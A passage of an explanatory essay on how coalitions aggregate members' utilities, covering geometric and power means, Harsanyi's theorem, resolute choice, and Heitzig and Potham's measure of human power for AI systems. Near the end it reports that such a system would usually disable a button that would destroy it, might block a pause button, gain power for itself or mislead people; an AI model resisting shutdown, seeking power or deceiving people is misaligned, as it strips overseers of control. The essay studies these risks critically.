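Both members would prefer the coin toss to the certain (5, 5), because 8.5 is more than 5. Taking the geometric average first therefore means overruling a unanimous preference to avoid an unequal result. Some people would accept this, and Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality between people for its own sake has a principled reason not to let unanimous preferences between gambles settle what is best.

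### The case for adding

Taking expectations first respects unanimous preferences but has a different drawback, which is that the coalition can strictly prefer a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. Suppose two members have one theatre ticket, which is worth 1 to whoever uses it. If they give it to one member outright, the result is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the geometric average is 0. If they toss a coin for it, each expects 1/2, so the geometric average is 1/2.

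Nobody who maximises the expected value of a single utility function could have this preference, since a lottery's expected utility can't exceed that of its best outcome. The preference breaks the *independence axiom*, one of the conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. If you consider A at least as good as B, the axiom requires you to consider a lottery that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, at least as good as one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C.

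In the ticket example, the coalition is indifferent between giving the ticket to the first member and giving it to the second. By the axiom, it should also be indifferent between either choice and a coin flip between them, but it prefers the coin flip.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many people see as a decisive reason to add utilities instead of multiplying them. Greaves states it with three conditions. The first two are that the overall ranking of lotteries and each person's own ranking satisfy the axioms of expected utility, including independence. The third is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. These conditions imply that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of people's expected utilities, once we have chosen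 a suitable scale for each person.

To see why, suppose a coin toss decides between two policies. Each member's expected utility is then midway between what the two policies would give them. If the group maximises expected utility, its value for the toss must also be midway between its values for the two policies. Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its values depend only on the members' expected utilities. So if we treat each list of members' expected utilities as a point, the group's value halfway between any two points is midway between its values at those points. A weighted sum plus a constant has this property, but the geometric average doesn't, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 1/2 halfway between them.

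Mongin (1994) gives a version that assumes only that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The group's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, but a weight can be zero or negative.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't tell us what the weights or scales should be, so it doesn't solve the plain average's problem with units. The theorem applies to what the members expect from a single policy or lottery, but the siblings' plain average of 6 for offer B combines results from three incompatible policies. The theorem therefore supports that average no more than the veil of ignorance supports the figure of 3.91.

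For joint results, though, the theorem implies that a group can both satisfy independence and always respect its members' unanimous preferences only if it adds. Taking the geometric average first can satisfy independence but will sometimes overrule those preferences, while taking expectations first respects them but gives up independence.

### Giving up independence

Garrabrant accepts that geometric averaging breaks the independence axiom, and argues that the axiom is wrong for groups that care about fairness. The main example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which would be wonderful for him and about as good as Boston for Alice.

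The following numbers, invented for illustration, fit the story.

| | Alice | Bob | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 5 | 2.24 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 3.62 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9 | 3 |

If California weren't a possibility, Alice and Bob would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they should plan on Atlanta as the alternative, because Bob already does so well from the plan that it is fair for Alice to have her choice if the job falls through. The chance of California is the same in both plans, so the independence axiom doesn't allow it to change their ranking of the two cities.

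The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. They choose the plan with Atlanta, and then Bob doesn't get the job. Looking only at the cities that are left, they now prefer Boston and would pay a penny to switch, even though they could have chosen the plan with Boston for free.

Garrabrant replies that they would refuse to switch. Bob accepted the risk of Atlanta in return for the chance of California, and his bad luck doesn't cancel the bargain. The couple choose a plan for all the possibilities and stick to it, even after some have been ruled out.

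*On The Independence Axiom* explains why this blocks the exploitation. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two assumptions about decisions made in stages. The first is that you carry out the plan you made, and the second is that your choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen. People who keep to their plans can't be tricked into paying to abandon them, so they are safe even if they reject the second assumption. Edward McClennen developed this approach in 1990 under the name *resolute choice*.

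The reply shows that the couple need not lose money, but they could still miss a better arrangement. Suppose Bob can pay Alice, and each unit of utility he gives up adds one unit to hers. If the job falls through, they could move to Boston and he could pay her 3.5. They would end up with (4.5, 1.5), which is better for both than the (4, 1) they would get in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that couples who can make such payments should maximise a sum, but assumes that money can't easily compensate someone for living in the wrong city.

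Another response is to keep the axiom and describe the outcomes in more detail. If "Atlanta after Bob missed out on the job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", the couple can rank it differently and still maximise a single utility function. But this works for almost any apparent violation of independence, so it makes the axiom much less useful as a test of whether a group is deciding well.

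Some critics also object to calling the couple's rule a preference. They see it as a procedure that two people with different preferences use to decide fairly, and they don't expect a procedure to satisfy axioms meant for one person's preferences. This seems right for the siblings, who want different things and share no goal beyond settling the matter. If theorists describe a single mind as a coalition of parts, it is harder to say whether its choices express one preference or a compromise between several.

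However we describe the rule, the members must be able to commit to the result of a toss. Suppose the two members toss for their theatre ticket and the first one wins. The result is now (1, 0), which has a geometric average of 0, while another toss would again score 1/2. If they applied the rule again after each toss, they would keep tossing and neither would see the play.

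## How much of one member's loss may others' gains offset?

If a coalition uses the plain average, large enough gains to others can offset any loss to a member, even the loss of everything. With the geometric average, they can do so only if the loss leaves the member above zero. Some coalitions may want a stricter limit, a level below which no gain to others could make up for a member's loss. Both averages belong to a larger family, and some other averages in that family set such a limit.

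### The power means

The family is called the *power means*, where "power" refers to an exponent, *p*. We raise every entry to the exponent, take the plain average, and then undo the exponent:

Mₚ(*x*) = [(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*).

When the exponent *p* is 1, the result is the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric average. When *p* is −1, it is the *harmonic average*, *n* divided by the sum of the entries' reciprocals. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest entry. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses this family to represent how decision-makers weigh people's interests, from utilitarians, who use the plain average, to egalitarians, who use the lowest entry.

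When the exponent is *p*, a small gain for a member whose entry is *x* raises the average in proportion to *x*ᵖ⁻¹. If one member has 2 hectares and another has 4, an extra tenth of a hectare counts the same for both when *p* is 1. It counts twice as much for the member with 2 when *p* is 0, four times as much when *p* is −1, and eight times as much when *p* is −2. Exponents below 1 therefore favour moving utility from the better off to the worse off, as *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Exponents above 1 favour the reverse. As *p* grows without limit, the average approaches the highest entry. *Optimal Voting* (2026) says this limit largely represents unfairness and includes it mainly because it is a special case of the family.

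| Offer | Plain (1) | Geometric (0) | Harmonic (−1) | Exponent −2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 5 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3.91 | 2.34 | 1.69 | 1 |
| C | 6.67 | 5.45 | 4.15 | 3.30 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Offer C, which halves the woodland sibling's entry and more than doubles the other two, still passes under the harmonic average (exponent −1) but fails once the exponent is below about −1.14. Offer B passes only if the exponent is above about 0.04, and offer D only if it is above about 0.2. So siblings who used an exponent of 1/2 would give some priority to whoever has least but would still accept an offer that leaves no woodland.

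### A floor under each member

With a negative exponent, others' gains can offset only a limited loss. The harmonic average rises only if the sum of the reciprocals falls. For the siblings, that sum starts at 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the woodland sibling's entry falls below 4/3, its reciprocal alone is more than 3/4. The other two reciprocals can't fall below zero, so gains in orchard and pasture can't bring the sum back to 3/4.

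If all *n* members start at *a* and the exponent is −*q*, the floor is

*a*/*n*^(1/*q*).

For three siblings and an exponent of −2, the floor is 4/√3, or about 2.31 hectares. Offer C leaves the woodland sibling with 2, so it would fail however much fruit and grazing land the neighbour added. The floor is lower in a larger coalition. If ten members each start at 4 and use the harmonic average, one of them could fall to just above 0.4 if the others gained enough.

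The floor also depends on the units. If the siblings count woodland in tenths of a hectare, offer C changes the vector from (4, 4, 40) to (9, 9, 20), which raises even the minimum from 4 to 9. Only the geometric average avoids this problem, but it has no floor above zero. A coalition that wants to cap compensation must therefore decide how to compare its members' utilities.

Even the minimum can rise when a member loses. If a change takes two members from (10, 4) to (6, 5), the minimum rises from 4 to 5, although the first member loses four times as much as the second gains. The harmonic average falls from 5.71 to 5.45. Lowering the exponent protects whoever ends up with least, sometimes at the expense of someone who has more. Protecting every member from loss requires the Pareto test.

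### Small refusals and large ones

Nebel and Stefánsson (2021) show in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* that a coalition cannot easily avoid extreme verdicts by choosing a mild exponent. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off, and you would refuse to take 0.9 units of wellbeing from Ann to give Bob 1, whatever level they started from. If you rank outcomes by adding up a value for each person's wellbeing, and extra wellbeing never counts for more at a higher level, you must also refuse to take 8 units from Ann to give Bob any amount, however large.

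This follows because your refusals imply that the value of an extra unit falls by more than a tenth every 1.9 units. The total value of all Bob's possible gains is therefore finite, just as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. A large enough loss to Ann outweighs that total.

Power means respond to proportions, so they don't treat a fixed loss the same way at every level, but they have a similar problem. Suppose two members start at (10, 10) and would refuse (9, 11.2), in which one loses 10% and the other gains 12%. Only power means with exponents below about −0.67 rank (9, 11.2) below (10, 10). With any of those exponents, if one member fell from 10 to below about 3.5, no gain to the other could make up for it.

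Nebel and Stefánsson find every response to this problem unpalatable. We could stop objecting to small inequalities, or accept the extreme refusals. We could also let inequality aversion vary with the stakes, as *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) does. Multiplying every entry by ten never changes how a power mean ranks outcomes. Under that paper's rankings, however, a coalition could accept an unequal outcome when little is at stake and refuse one with the same proportions when the stakes are larger.

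### Small gains to many members

A floor limits how much of a loss one member's large gain can offset, but it doesn't limit what many small gains can offset together. Suppose one member of a large coalition falls from 4 to 1 while the others rise from 4 to 4.1. The first member's reciprocal rises by 0.75, and each other member's falls by about 0.0061. Under the harmonic average, 124 of these small gains are enough to justify the loss.

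The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example where this seems wrong. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching.

Anyone who agrees with Scanlon will find it hard to avoid the other extreme. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) assume that tiny gains to the well-off can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. They also assume that copying the whole population several times doesn't change any ranking, which is true of every power mean. Together with some standard conditions, these assumptions imply that the worst-off person must have absolute priority, even when a tiny gain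 for that person means large losses for everyone else.

Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, drops the assumption about copying and finds that a conflict remains. We can see it by applying two reasonable rules in turn to a group of 4 poor people and 120 rich ones. Under the first rule, a gain of 10 for a poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of any number of rich people. Under the second, a gain of 3 for each of five people outweighs a loss of 2 for one person.

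We apply the first rule once for each poor person, so each poor person gains 10 and each rich person loses 4. Then we apply the second rule six times for each poor person, using a different group of five rich people each time. This costs each poor person 12 and gives each rich person 3. Every step was supposed to be an improvement, but each poor person ends up 2 worse off and each rich person 1 worse off.

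Sakamoto shows that the conflict disappears if the second rule requires gains for a fixed share of the population instead of a fixed number of people. A coalition could then let gains to, say, half of the other members outweigh a small loss to one, without letting gains to five members do so regardless of the coalition's size. The drawback is that copying the population can change the result.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure

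Heitzig and Potham faced the same kind of choice for an AI system meant to protect the power of many people. They proposed a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and reworked it in August 2026, deriving more of its formulas from axioms.

The measure starts with a person's *goal-attainment capability*, C, for each goal they might have. C is 1 if the person has already reached the goal. Otherwise it is the capability they can expect to have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor. Unlike attainable utility, C accounts for the mistakes people make and what others are likely to do. The axioms for C require, for example, that it be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. More than one formula satisfies the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

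A person's individual power, in bits, combines their capabilities for all *m* possible goals:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + … + Cₘ^ζ).

The axioms build this formula up piece by piece:

- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations shouldn't affect which of them gives the person more power. This leads to a sum with a separate term for each goal.
- Delaying every goal equally shouldn't change any ranking. This makes each term a power of C.
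- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. This "reliability preference" requires ζ to be greater than 1.
- A person's power in two unrelated situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a ζ of 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses whose four possible results all differ has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

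To combine the power of *n* people, they use

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)).

This is easier to interpret if we write *N* for 2^I, roughly the number of goals a person can reliably attain. The sum in brackets is then N₁^(−ξ) + … + Nₙ^(−ξ). For a fixed number of people, P therefore ranks situations the same way as a power mean of those people's *N*s with exponent −ξ.

Either of two further axioms is enough to make the exponent negative. The axioms about unaffected people and equal delays allow positive exponents, the geometric average and negative exponents. *Limited trade-off* requires that, for two equally powerful people, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other can offset. The geometric average and positive exponents fail this because logarithms and positive powers grow without limit. Under the geometric average, for example, if one person falls from eight goals to one,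 the other can offset this by rising from eight to more than 64. With a negative exponent, a gain can at most reduce the second person's term to zero, so some losses are too large to offset.

The other axiom, *inequality aversion*, requires aggregate power to rise whenever a more powerful person gives some of their bits to a less powerful one without the two changing places. Taking the geometric average of the *N*s amounts to adding up bits, so such a transfer doesn't change the result. If two people go from eight goals and two goals to four each, their bits change from 3 and 1 to 2 each, and the axiom counts this as an improvement even though the total number of goals falls from ten to eight. Someone could favour equality in the number of goals and still reject this axiom, so limited trade-off is the more direct argument against the geometric average.

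The 2025 version sets ξ to 1 to protect a person's "last binary choice". If two people have one bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to zero. This protection fails when three people have one bit each. The sum in brackets starts at 3/2, and it falls below 3/2 if one person drops to zero bits while the other two rise above two bits each. The 2026 paper gives the general rule that the last bit is safe from gains to *k* other people if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, so protecting it from gains to three others requires a ξ of at least 2.

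The trade-offs are less strict for people with many options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has 100 can be offset by giving two more to another person with 100, or five more to someone with 200.

### Are the members goals or persons?

Heitzig and Potham prefer one person's capability to be concentrated on some goals rather than spread evenly, but they prefer power to be equal across people. A coalition's members could be treated like one person's goals or like separate people, and how much of one member's loss others' gains may offset depends on which we choose.

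Suppose a coalition of two can have capabilities of (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). If the members are two goals of one agent, we add the squares and get 0.82 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the agent has more power with the unequal option. If they are two people with one goal each, ζ and ξ combine into an exponent of −2, so we add the reciprocals of the squares instead. This gives about 101 for the unequal option and 8 for the equal one. A lower sum is better here, so the equal option is far better.

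The siblings' offers are just as sensitive to this choice if we treat hectares as proportional to capabilities. As three goals of one agent, the siblings have a sum of squares of 48 if they decline, and 77, 170, 166 and 1,800 for offers A to D. All four offers pass, and B even beats C. As three people, they should accept only offer A. (This stretches the measure, since Heitzig and Potham require everyone's possible goals to cover every state of the world, and the siblings have one fixed goal each.)

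The usual reason to treat people separately is that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. When you suffer now for a larger benefit later, you are compensated because you get the benefit yourself. An article on the *separateness of persons* calls this the standard interpretation of the idea and quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to using one person for another's benefit.

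The argument also applies to risks, where the person who loses may never be compensated. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, imagine a child, Albert, with poor eyesight. If nobody intervenes, he has a 50% chance of gaining full sight and a 50% chance of a loss no larger than the possible gain. A stranger who lets this happen can tell Albert that the gamble was in his interest. Now suppose the possible gain would go to Bob, another child with equally poor eyesight, while Albert still faces the possible loss. The sizes and probabilities are the same, but the stranger can only say that Albert bore the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some losses are worth risking in the first case but not in the second.

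By this standard, the siblings are separate persons. The woodland sibling gets nothing from a larger orchard unless the others share the proceeds. Partners who pool all their profits are closer to a single person, because each benefits when any part of the business does well.

A single mind with several parts has a better claim to be treated as one agent with several goals. Someone who gives up painting to become a better violinist experiences both the loss and the gain, so it would be odd to say that their painting part had a right to its last bit of power. But if we think of the parts as having interests of their own, so that one can be badly off while another flourishes, the argument from compensation applies to them too.

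Even if the members are one agent's goals, capability need not be concentrated. If a person will turn out to have one of two goals with equal probability, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both give them a 50% chance of success. Someone who cares only about that chance would be indifferent between them, which corresponds to a ζ of 1 and the plain average. Heitzig and Potham choose a higher ζ because they want AI systems to reduce uncertainty. Someone who has both goals at once, such as raising a child and keeping a job, might well prefer reasonable progress on each. The plain average therefore seems a better default for one agent's fixed goals than the sum of squares.

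### An AI system that pursues the measure

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should try to increase people's aggregate power over the long term. They add penalties for uncertainty and for power that varies over time. The system is more likely to choose actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest, because the measure may miss something important about power.

In simple models, they derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective:

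- **Limited menus.** People sometimes pick the wrong option, and do so more often when there are many. The system therefore offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With a ζ of 2, that is about six options for a β of 2 and nineteen for a β of 3.
- **Confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the system asks them to confirm once before it acts. This raises their capability from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly because of the delay.
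- **Commitments.** The system promises in advance how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.
- **Sharing.** It generally divides resources equally between two people, unless power grows much faster than resources do.

Some of the other behaviour is more worrying. The system will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system leaves the button working only if the chance of the person pressing it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. The system might also gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else, or mislead people about one another if their false beliefs helped them coordinate.

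Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They also warn that designers could distort the measure through their choice of possible goals, for instance by listing many variations of one goal and few of another. A flawed model of how people behave could lead the system to conclude wrongly that it was empowering them.

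In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot shares a gridworld with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The gridworld had only one person in it, so the robot never had to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.
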